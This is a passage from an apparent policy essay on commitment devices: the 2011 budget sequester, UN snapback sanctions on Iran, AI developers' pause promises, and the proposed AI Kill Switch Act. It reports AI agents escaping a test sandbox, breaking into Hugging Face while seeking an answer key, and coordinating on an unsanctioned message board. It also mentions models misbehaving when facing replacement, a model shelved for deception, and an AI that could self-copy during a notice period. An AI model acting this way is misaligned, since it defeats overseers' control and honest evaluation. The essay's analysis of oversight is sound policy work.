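Congress returned to the idea in August 2011, during a dispute over the government's borrowing limit. The Budget Control Act capped annual spending to save about $900 billion over ten years, and created a committee of six Republicans and six Democrats to find at least $1.2 trillion more in savings. If Congress failed to pass such a plan, automatic cuts would make up the difference.

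| Step | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Savings required | $1,200 billion |
| After subtracting 18 percent for lower interest payments | $984 billion |
| Per year from 2013 to 2021 | $109.3 billion |
| From defence, per year | $54.7 billion |
| From other programmes, per year | $54.7 billion |

The defence cuts were meant to be intolerable to Republicans and the other cuts intolerable to Democrats, but the committee gave up in November 2011. President Barack Obama then promised to veto any attempt to cancel the cuts without a replacement. Eleven months later, in an election debate, he said the cuts "will not happen". Congress postponed them for two months and took $24 billion off the first year's total, leaving $85.3 billion. The cuts took effect on 1 March 2013, reducing most defence budgets by nearly 8 percent, other annual programmes by about 5 percent and Medicare payments by 2 percent.

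Each party disliked the cuts, but not as much as what the other party wanted in exchange for avoiding them. Republicans would have had to accept higher taxes, and Democrats would have had to accept cuts to health and pension benefits. Suppose each party valued giving way at −10, the automatic cuts at −6, and the other party giving way at 0. If the other party held firm, each would do better to let the cuts happen. Harsher cuts, valued at −12, might have produced a deal, but each party would still have had a reason to hold out, hoping the other would give way first. Most of the harm also fell on people outside Congress, such as government employees who lost pay.

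The groups that could make their losses visible escaped the cuts first. In April 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration put air traffic controllers on unpaid leave, and flights ran late across the country. Within a week Congress let the agency move up to $253 million from other accounts to bring them back. About 57,000 children lost their places in Head Start, a preschool programme for poor families, but Congress passed no similar measure for them that spring.

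Four later deals then raised the spending caps.

| Deal | Years covered | Increase in the caps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2013 | 2014–2015 | $63 billion |
| November 2015 | 2016–2017 | $80 billion |
| February 2018 | 2018–2019 | $296 billion |
| August 2019 | 2020–2021 | about $320 billion |

From 2018 the caps were higher than those Congress had set before the automatic cuts. Congress paid for part of this increase by extending the Medicare cuts to later years, so it spent more immediately and again promised to save later. War spending did not count towards the caps, and Congress used that exemption to fund some ordinary military costs.

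The sequester still had an effect. Annual appropriated spending fell from about $1.35 trillion in 2011 to under $1.2 trillion in 2014, although the withdrawal from Iraq and the end of an economic stimulus explain part of the fall. Making the cuts the default made them hard to stop at first, because both houses and the president had to agree on a replacement. Once they agreed, they were free to rewrite the law, so the cuts did not last.

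### Sanctions that no veto could stop

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. A plain threat to bring back UN sanctions if Iran cheated would have been weak, because Russia or China could have vetoed them. The Security Council can impose sanctions only if at least nine of its fifteen members vote for them and none of the five permanent members vetoes them.

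Resolution 2231, which endorsed the agreement, made the Council vote on keeping the relief instead. The text, in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), sets out the procedure known as snapback:

1. A state that takes part in the agreement notifies the Council of what it believes is a significant failure to comply.
2. If no member proposes a resolution to continue the relief within ten days, the Council's president must propose one.
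3. The Council votes within 30 days of the notification.
4. If it does not adopt the resolution, the old sanctions return at midnight after the thirtieth day.

Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop this, because the sanctions would return if nothing passed, but the United States, Britain or France could veto a resolution that continued the relief. As a simplified example, suppose each of the five permanent members independently has an even chance of wanting the sanctions back. Under the ordinary rule all five must accept them, which has a 1 in 32 chance (about 3 percent). Under the reversed rule one member is enough, and the chance rises to 31 in 32 (about 97 percent). The reversed rule also makes a mistaken penalty just as hard to stop as a justified one.

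Under the resolution, the notifying state could keep the sanctions relief in place by telling the Council within the 30 days that Iran had resolved the issue. This gave Iran a reason to make concessions after that period had begun. The resolution also recorded Iran's counter-threat to treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop honouring the agreement. The arrangement would expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the agreement's formal adoption.

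The United States tried to use the procedure in 2020, two years after President Trump withdrew from the agreement. Almost every other member of the Council replied that the United States was no longer a participant and had no right to use it, and the UN did not restore the sanctions. Negotiators had designed the procedure so that a veto could not block the penalty, but they had not prevented disputes over who could trigger it.

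### Thirty days in 2025

Snapback's early record is hard to interpret because Iran kept to the agreement's limits until 2019 but also expected economic benefits from doing so. Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018 and restored American sanctions, which removed much of that benefit. Iran began breaking the limits the following year, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent purity, close to the 90 percent used in weapons. Schelling's point about the implied promise in a threat applies here, since the reversed default protected the UN's power to punish Iran but nothing comparable protected Iran's reward for complying.

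Britain, France and Germany also waited about six years after the first breaches. They notified the Council on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before their power to do so expired. They had reasons to hold back, because triggering snapback would end what remained of the agreement and use up their main source of leverage. Under the procedure, Russia and China could not block the penalty, but the three governments could still delay it, and only the deadline forced them to choose.

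They offered to extend the arrangement if Iran resumed cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, dealt with concerns about its uranium stockpile, and returned to serious negotiations. Security Council Report (2025) notes that South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, introduced the required resolution on 8 September. The next day, Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA in Cairo. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025) quotes the Russian ambassador as saying that the agreement covered all of Iran's nuclear sites, including those that Israel and the United States had bombed in June. The French ambassador replied that Iran had neither resumed cooperation nor disclosed where its 450 kilograms of enriched uranium were, which he called "a minimal demand".

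The threat therefore seems to have led Iran to make a partial concession on paper. It is less clear that Iran would have honored the concession, and the June bombing gave both sides other reasons to act as they did.

On 19 September the Council voted on continuing the relief. Only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, with nine against and two abstaining, so the resolution failed without a veto. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records the main objections. Russia denied that there were any legal, political or procedural grounds for snapback, and China blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal. Britain answered that snapback required only that a participant give notice of what it believed was a significant failure. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which failed by the same margin.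 The sanctions returned on 27 September.

### Sanctions without inspectors

Iran called the procedure "legally void", and in November 2025 it ended the Cairo agreement. Russia's deputy ambassador denied that snapback had happened or ever would. The UN Secretariat disagreed and restored the sanctions list, but governments and companies have to enforce the list, and two of the Council's most powerful members do not recognize it.

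Before the sanctions took effect, the Iran analyst Behnam Ben Taleblu told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge snapback by whether Western governments could recreate a panel of experts to help enforce them. Snapback formally revived the panel and a Security Council committee to oversee the sanctions, but it has failed his test because the UN secretary-general's candidates for the panel never won approval. At a meeting in June 2026, the United States complained that two members were blocking the committee's regular report. Liberia asked the UN Secretariat to report in the meantime, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*.

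The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* explains that the committee has no fixed term but the panel does. Renewing the panel therefore took an ordinary vote, and on 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed the renewal, though eleven members voted for it. Resolution 2231 had reversed the default for the sanctions but not for the people who would monitor them. The Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that Western governments may set up their own monitoring team, as they did after Russia ended the UN panel on North Korea in 2024.

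Iran has not returned to compliance. In 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with it again, and Iran attacked neighbouring Gulf states. The IAEA has said that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, but inspectors have been unable to check the stockpile since the strikes of June 2025. On 9 September 2026 the agency's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). In November, Iranian MPs debated leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons (Euronews, 2026, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*). Later that month, the head of the parliament's security committee said parliament would quickly pass a law to leave the treaty once the country's leaders decided to, the Russian newspaper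 Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026) reported.

The two wars and separate American sanctions probably affected Iran's choices more than snapback did, and inspectors had lost access three months before the UN sanctions returned. But restoring those sanctions gave Iran another reason to end cooperation and left the three governments unable to make the same threat again.

### A penalty an AI developer would have to vote down

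A law for AI could copy the snapback procedure closely. If a developer's system committed a listed violation, such as copying its own model weights to an outside computer, a regulator would issue a notice, and the developer's permission to run the system would end after 30 days unless a board voted to continue it. A deadlocked board would leave the penalty in place, so the developer and its customers would have to win a majority. Some proposals build a similar default into the hardware, through chip licences that lapse unless renewed.

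The budget laws suggest that a rule for punishing AI systems should use a trigger that the developer controls, and that compliance should be tested all year round. A rule that relied on one scheduled safety test would invite the same kind of manoeuvre as moving the military payday. The developer could postpone a risky update until after the test, or the system might behave well only during the test. The rule should also penalise each developer only for its own violations. If one company's offence led to cuts in computing power for the whole industry, each company might wait for the others to improve, as the two parties did in 2011.

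In the United States, fewer officials could be given the power to issue the notice than in 1985. *Bowsher* rules out an official whom Congress can remove, and *Trump v. Slaughter* would probably rule out a regulator whom the president cannot remove. That leaves officials who answer to the president, and the president may want the system to keep running. The law could require these officials to issue a notice whenever a specified monitor reported a violation, and let a court enforce that duty, but they might still dispute the report. Letting several bodies each issue a notice would make it harder for any one of them to block the penalty, but it would also make the trigger easier to fake, because deceiving any one of them would be enough.

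The inspectors would need the same protection as the penalty. If their budget or appointments depended on a yearly vote, a developer's allies could stop anyone from detecting violations without repealing the law. Their funding could instead continue automatically, and inspectors could stay in their posts until successors arrived.

A legislature would also have to expect disruptions like the air traffic delays. If a shutdown disrupted hospitals in its first week, politicians would probably exempt them at once, and other users would ask for the same treatment. Exempting a few essential uses in advance would leave less to negotiate under pressure. A smaller penalty, such as a three-month ban on signing up new customers, would also give fewer people an urgent reason to get it cancelled.

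The 30-day wait works for a developer, whose offices and bank accounts will still be there when it ends. A misaligned AI could use the month to copy itself elsewhere or persuade board members to vote for it. The regulator would therefore have to isolate the system on the day of the notice, and the board would decide afterwards whether the penalty should stand.

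## AI companies' promises to stop

AI companies began promising to stop work on dangerous models several years before legislators proposed to make them do so. Unlike the punishments discussed so far, these promises usually take effect when a model is able to cause harm, rather than when it commits an offence, so stopping the model is a form of containment. The promises still provide evidence on whether a company will carry out an expensive stop that it announced in advance, which takes the same resolve as shutting down a valuable model for misbehaving.

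### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). The policy set out a scale of AI Safety Levels, with stricter security and safety measures for more dangerous models, and placed Anthropic's own models at level 2. The company promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its models became too capable for the measures in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described this promise as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and said the company was adopting the policy unilaterally.

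The trigger was fairly precise:

1. Anthropic would test a model every three months, and each time the effective computing power used to train it grew fourfold.
2. It would set the tests to give a warning early, with a sixfold safety margin, so that a model was unlikely to cross the real danger line between tests.
3. If a test gave a warning and the security measures for the next level were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious.
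4. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the measures were in place.
5. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down its weights immediately, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, it said that other companies' dangerous models would not excuse dangerous models of its own. The main exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its rules only after consulting governments.

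### Three years of revisions

| | September 2023 | May 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When must Anthropic pause or delay? | When its models outgrow its safety measures | When a model in training needs better security than it has | When it has a clear lead, or when all its close rivals are demonstrably safer |
| Can it relax its safeguards because of a rival? | Only in an extreme emergency | Yes, if a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or is about to | Yes, since the strictest safeguards are now recommendations for the whole industry |
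| Must it ever delete a model's weights? | Senior staff would consider it | Yes, if it cannot protect them | No |

Anthropic loosened the policy gradually at first. In October 2024 it extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the sixfold margin. It said the shorter interval had led to rushed work. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed the tests in one area to establish the margin. The October revision also made the policy stricter in one way, by requiring Anthropic to show that a model was safely below a threshold instead of waiting for a test to give a warning.

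In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. In May it activated its level 3 safeguards and narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by employees with ongoing access to the weights, arguing that too few employees had such access to affect the risk much.

A new footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own model would then add little to the risk. Anthropic had refused to accept this argument in 2023. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

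The biggest change came in February 2026. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry recommendations it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a model capable enough to replace its research staff or roughly double the pace of AI progress:

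- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. The promise lapses if it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good.

In April 2026 Anthropic added that it remains free to pause at any other time. Any company is free to do this, and the statement does not commit Anthropic to anything.

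### Learning or backing down?

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial did not show that the risk was high. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable attackers "currently not possible".

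The policy also includes an argument about competition. If a careful developer stopped and others did not, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Suppose three developers each add 1 percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe. If one stops and nothing else changes, the risk falls from 3 to 2 percent. But if its customers and researchers move to the other two, and each of those then adds 1.5 points, the risk stays at 3 percent. The argument therefore depends on how much of a paused company's work would move elsewhere, and there is little evidence because no leading developer has paused for long.

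Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, say that Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy included a commitment to pause. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers believe the company broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. The Wall Street Journal attributed the policy change to competitive pressure, an explanation thezvi considers oversimplified but not wrong.

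Anthropic did not technically break its promise, because it had always reserved the right to amend the policy and did so by the published procedure before any model had triggered a pause. It had also learned more since 2023 about how ambiguous the tests would be. But it had already considered dangerous rivals in 2023 and refused to treat them as an excuse. On that point, the main change was that Anthropic now had more to lose by keeping its promise, as is usual in cases of time inconsistency.

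The new promises may be more believable because they require less, like the modest inflation targets in Barro and Gordon's model. A company with a clear lead can wait without losing many customers, since they have nowhere better to go. The second promise is less likely to take effect, because one secretive or careless competitor could prevent it. If Anthropic had five competitors, and each independently had an 80 percent chance of providing the evidence, the chance that all five would do so would be only about 33 percent.

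### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two danger thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

A separate clause allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm this and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. A blog post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concludes that the framework "isn't much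 of a commitment" because of how it handles the level of assurance that safeguards must provide.

The clause is stricter than Anthropic's 2025 footnote, which allowed the company to act on a forecast of what a rival would do. But it still ties OpenAI's minimum standard to the behaviour of a careless competitor. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and a rival's rated 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI would decide whether that condition was met.

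### Three weeks in August

OpenAI faced a test of the framework in 2026. In July, agents running on its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it was developing.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run and many other jobs involving Astra, but continued training on a smaller scale. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research. The new monitoring alone used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

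OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated Astra as Critical and announced that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The framework required a halt only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, so the company could argue that it had complied. But OpenAI itself had written the new standard, tested the model against it and decided when to resume. It had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August.

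These weeks are good evidence that OpenAI will delay valuable work when it is worried, but weaker evidence that a rule can make it stop for longer than it wants to. The pause would also have been a poor punishment, because it delayed Astra, which had no part in the break-in.

### A release cancelled by choice

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), adds that the Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

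Of these cases, this one is the closest to a penalty for misbehaviour, because OpenAI acted on the model's behaviour rather than its capabilities. But the company used its own judgment, and it had ordinary reasons to stop. A model that deceives customers and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and a replacement was probably only weeks away. OpenAI therefore needed no commitment device, and its decision is weak evidence of what it would do if a misbehaving model were already earning a large share of its revenue and had no replacement.

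### From Seoul to the White House

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to define what level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

A joint promise could spare each company from having to stop while its rivals continued. But under the commitments, each company chose its own thresholds and could change its approach if it explained why. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that its scaling policy helped to satisfy the commitments. Its 2026 policy does not mention them and is hard to reconcile with a promise to stop regardless of what competitors do.

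The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a newer set of voluntary commitments, focuses on oversight. Companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to check against.

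### Who can change the promises, and at what cost

| Promise | Who can change or reinterpret it? | Who would notice? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's policy | Its board, after consulting an outside trust | Anyone can compare published versions, but mostly insiders see the full test results |
| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI | The public would learn of relaxed safeguards if OpenAI announced them as promised |
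| Seoul commitments | Each company, by revising its own thresholds | Anyone who reads the companies' safety frameworks |
| White House accord | Its signatories, since it is voluntary | Outside auditors, once the companies hire them |

None of these promises includes a forfeit like the one in Schelling's house-buyer example. The main penalty for backing out is a loss of trust among customers, employees and officials, and a company can reduce that loss by backing out early. Suppose a company would lose 10 units of value by pausing, 8 by breaking its promise during a crisis, and 2 by rewriting the promise a year beforehand. It loses least by rewriting the promise, which is then no longer in place when the crisis comes.

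One remedy would be to make any change that weakens a promise take effect only after a delay of, say, two years, so that a company could not drop the promise when it saw the trigger approaching. Anthropic currently has to publish a new version of its policy only by the day it takes effect. Its board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, but the policy does not give the trust a veto. The delay would have to be in a contract or law that somebody else could enforce, because the board could remove a delay written only into the policy.

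Some laws require companies to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic meets these requirements partly through a separate document, so its voluntary promises do not automatically become legal duties.

Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a trigger had been met. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of an entry-level researcher. The opposite finding would have required Anthropic to make a formal case that the model was safe. Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out this ability was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. When a finding of danger would force a company to stop, the people assessing the danger are under pressure not to find it. The 2026 policy relieves some of this pressure, because Anthropic can now report a high risk without having to pause. Its reports may therefore be more candid, but they will also have less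 effect on what it does.

Auditors could help with this problem if they had access to the tests and did not depend on the company for future work. They would make a broken promise more visible, but the company would face a greater penalty only if customers, courts or governments acted on the auditors' findings.

### Anthropic's promise to keep retired models

Anthropic has also made a promise that limits what it can do to a model. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), it promised to keep the weights of all models that it releases publicly or uses heavily itself for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included some models' bad behavior in tests when they faced replacement, the value of older models to users and researchers, and the possibility that models have interests of their own.

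Under this promise, Anthropic can still switch a released model off but cannot destroy it. The promise could make a shutdown less frightening to an AI that wants to run again. It could also make compliance more attractive, because Anthropic will eventually retire well-behaved models too. The table applies these two effects to the threat game, in which undetected or unpunished defiance is worth 5 to the AI.

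| What the developer does | AI's payoff from complying | AI's payoff if punished | Chance of punishment needed to deter it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps no weights | 2 | 0 | Above 60 percent |
| Keeps all weights, which only softens the punishment | 2 | 1 | Above 75 percent |
| Keeps all weights, which also improves retirement | 3 | 1 | Above 50 percent |
| Keeps only the weights of models that complied | 3 | 0 | Above 40 percent |

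The last option deters best in these invented numbers, but Anthropic's promise makes no exception for models that misbehave. Keeping every model's weights can still deter better than keeping none if the AI cares enough about what happens to it after an ordinary retirement.

This promise to preserve weights should be easier to keep than a promise to pause, because storing a model costs very little compared with halting the development of a new one. But outsiders cannot easily check that the weights still exist, and nobody can undo a deletion. For a few months the promise was also in tension with Anthropic's scaling policy, which required the company to delete weights it could not protect from theft. The purpose of that clause was containment, but the model would lose as much as if it were deleted as punishment. Anthropic dropped the clause when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

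## The AI Kill Switch Act and California's shutdown plan

A company that promises to stop a dangerous model can rewrite the promise before keeping it becomes expensive, but a law could give the decision to somebody else. In 2026 members of Congress and the governor of California proposed letting officials order an AI company to shut down a model, and the European Commission became able to use a similar power. These measures allow officials to stop a model but do not require them to, so an AI would still have a reason to expect them to back down.

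### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Before starting to train a very large model, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He then convened a group of experts, whose 2025 report did not recommend a shutdown requirement.

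SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, also left out a shutdown requirement. It instead requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, protects whistleblowers, and lets the state's attorney general seek penalties. California's Legislative Analyst's Office describes the requirements as largely public reporting. They make it easier to learn that a model has misbehaved but give nobody a new power to shut it down.

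### The break-in at Hugging Face

The idea returned in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment. Agents running on the models escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, the agents used a combination of OpenAI's GPT and a model the company had not yet released.

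Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, writes in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* that the model tried to find the answer key because that was the fastest way to pass the test (Lieu, 2026). The independent evaluator METR found in its August investigation that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that they mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored. In both accounts, the agents were trying to succeed at their task in a way OpenAI had not intended.

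OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July. Two days later, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The press release from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents the bill as a response to the incident. But the draft is time-stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, which may explain why the bill fits the incident so poorly.

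### Which companies the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to a company that runs a covered AI system, offers it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. The bill exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

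Both thresholds have gaps. If cloud prices halved, a system that cost $150 million in computing to develop would count as a $75 million system and no longer be covered. A model released in March 2026 earned nothing in 2025, so, read literally, the bill would not cover its developer because of that model until 2027, when customers may already have moved to a newer one. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions of a covered company and a covered technology every year, so the Secretary could close these gaps.

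Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down entirely. The department would have 90 days after the bill became law to write the detailed rules.

### From an incident to an order

The bill sets out the following procedure:

1. The company reports a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it.
2. The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and decides whether a covered incident has occurred.
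3. If one has, the Secretary "may order" the company to take action proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, up to a full shutdown.
4. The company carries out the order as soon as practicable. It also preserves the model weights and the records of what the system did, and tells users how the order affects them.
5. The department checks compliance through an audit, an inspection or similar means, and the Secretary reports to Congress.
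6. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails.
7. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, within 60 days.

Under the sixth step, a shutdown continues if the Secretary does nothing, which reverses the default much as the UN's snapback procedure did. But until the Secretary has issued an order, doing nothing leaves the model running, however serious the incident. In the threat game from the first section, the Secretary would still get a payoff of 6 for letting the offence pass and 3 for punishing it, so the bill would not make the threat credible.

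The Act might do more through one of its milder provisions, which requires the Secretary, when writing the rules, to consider making companies able to move users to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. Suppose the Secretary's payoff is 3 from punishing an offence and 6 from letting it pass, and 4 of those 6 points come from continuing to use the AI. A backup that fully replaced the AI would raise the payoff from punishing to 7, and the Secretary would then shut the model down without a commitment device. But the Secretary doesn't have to adopt the backup requirement.

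The order is also designed for containment rather than punishment. A measure has to suit the immediacy of the incident, so officials would struggle to justify a long shutdown as punishment once the danger has passed. The company must keep the model's weights, so a shutdown doesn't destroy the model. Lieu's office says the purpose of preserving records is to learn from failures. The bill doesn't specify how long a shutdown lasts or what the company must show to end it.

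### Fines for disobedience

A company that violated the bill could be fined up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. It would be fined for lacking a shutdown mechanism, failing to report an incident or defying an order, but not for the incident itself. A company whose model caused ten deaths would owe nothing under the bill if it had a shutdown mechanism, reported the deaths on time and obeyed the Secretary, although it might face lawsuits under other laws.

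The maximum fine of $20 million a day would be severe for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, because it is almost 15 times the $1.4 million or so that the company earns from the model each day. But a company that earned $20 billion a year from a model would take in about $55 million a day, so it could pay the fine and have $35 million left before costs. The fine equals daily revenue when a model earns about $7.3 billion a year. A very successful developer might therefore prefer to pay, so the more important sanction is probably the Secretary's power to refer the case to the attorney general, who could ask a court to enforce the order.

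The smaller fine may also be too low to make companies report incidents. Suppose a company expects a ten-day shutdown that would cost it $300 million in revenue. If it hides the incident and the department discovers this 100 days after the report was due, the fine is at most $200 million. The company would save money by hiding the incident even if it were certain to be caught, though it would also risk damage to its reputation and a harsher order.

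Another clause excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company fixes the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is sensible for a faulty reporting form, but it could also excuse the failure the bill is meant to prevent. A company whose shutdown switch did not work in an emergency could repair it three weeks later and arguably would not have broken the law.

### Testing the bill on the July break-in

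The bill defines four kinds of covered incident. The table compares each with the break-in, leaving aside for now that the break-in began in a test.

| Covered incident | Does the July break-in fit? |
| --- | --- |
| Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down, or interference with one | Probably not, since the offence was a break-in rather than resistance to a shutdown order |
| Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage | Probably not, since the known harm was to one company's security |
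| Concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | Possibly, since METR found that the agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board |
| A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | Yes, on most readings |

The fourth definition is broad because it requires only that the system pursues an unintended goal, not that people are unable to regain control. OpenAI plainly had not meant the models to attack another company, though it could object that it had prompted them to attempt advanced hacking.

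The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it or provoking it to misbehave, and the bill requires it to take place in a controlled environment. The government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents entered Hugging Face's computers, because they had then left any controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that its evaluation was "other structured testing", which the bill does not define or confine to a controlled environment. A court might accept either argument.

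Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, while the break-in involved a model OpenAI had not released. The released model that was also involved could still bring the incident under the bill if it met the revenue test, but the bill would probably not have applied if an unreleased model had acted alone. Developers often test and use their strongest models internally before release, so this exclusion applies to some of the models most able to cause such an incident.

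Even if the bill had applied, an order might not have achieved much. By the time OpenAI disclosed the break-in, the immediate task was to secure its testing environment. Shutting down the released model would have cut off customers who had nothing to do with the test. Congress could make the bill fit such cases better by ending the testing exclusion as soon as a system affects computers outside the test, and by covering models that a company uses only internally.

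### The June block on Anthropic's models

In June 2026, a month before the break-in, the US government took two models offline without a kill switch law. The Commerce Department did this by placing export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards to make the model find security weaknesses and demonstrate how to exploit them.

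The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Roll Call reports that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on 9 June, so the episode lasted three weeks at most.

The block is some evidence that officials will act against a valuable model and accept the disruption. It is weaker evidence that they would punish an AI for defiance, because the government was worried about what people might do with the models, not about anything the models had done on their own. The block was also short, so officials did not have to withstand complaints for long.

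Lieu's office called the use of export law awkward and said the bill addressed the problem, but the bill's text makes that doubtful. The Secretary could issue an order only after deciding that a covered incident had occurred, and a method of bypassing safeguards is not clearly one of the four kinds of covered incident. If the Amazon researchers found the method through structured testing, the exclusion would also apply. The bill would give the government a clearer procedure for models that misbehave, but officials worried about misuse might still turn to export controls.

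### California's order and report

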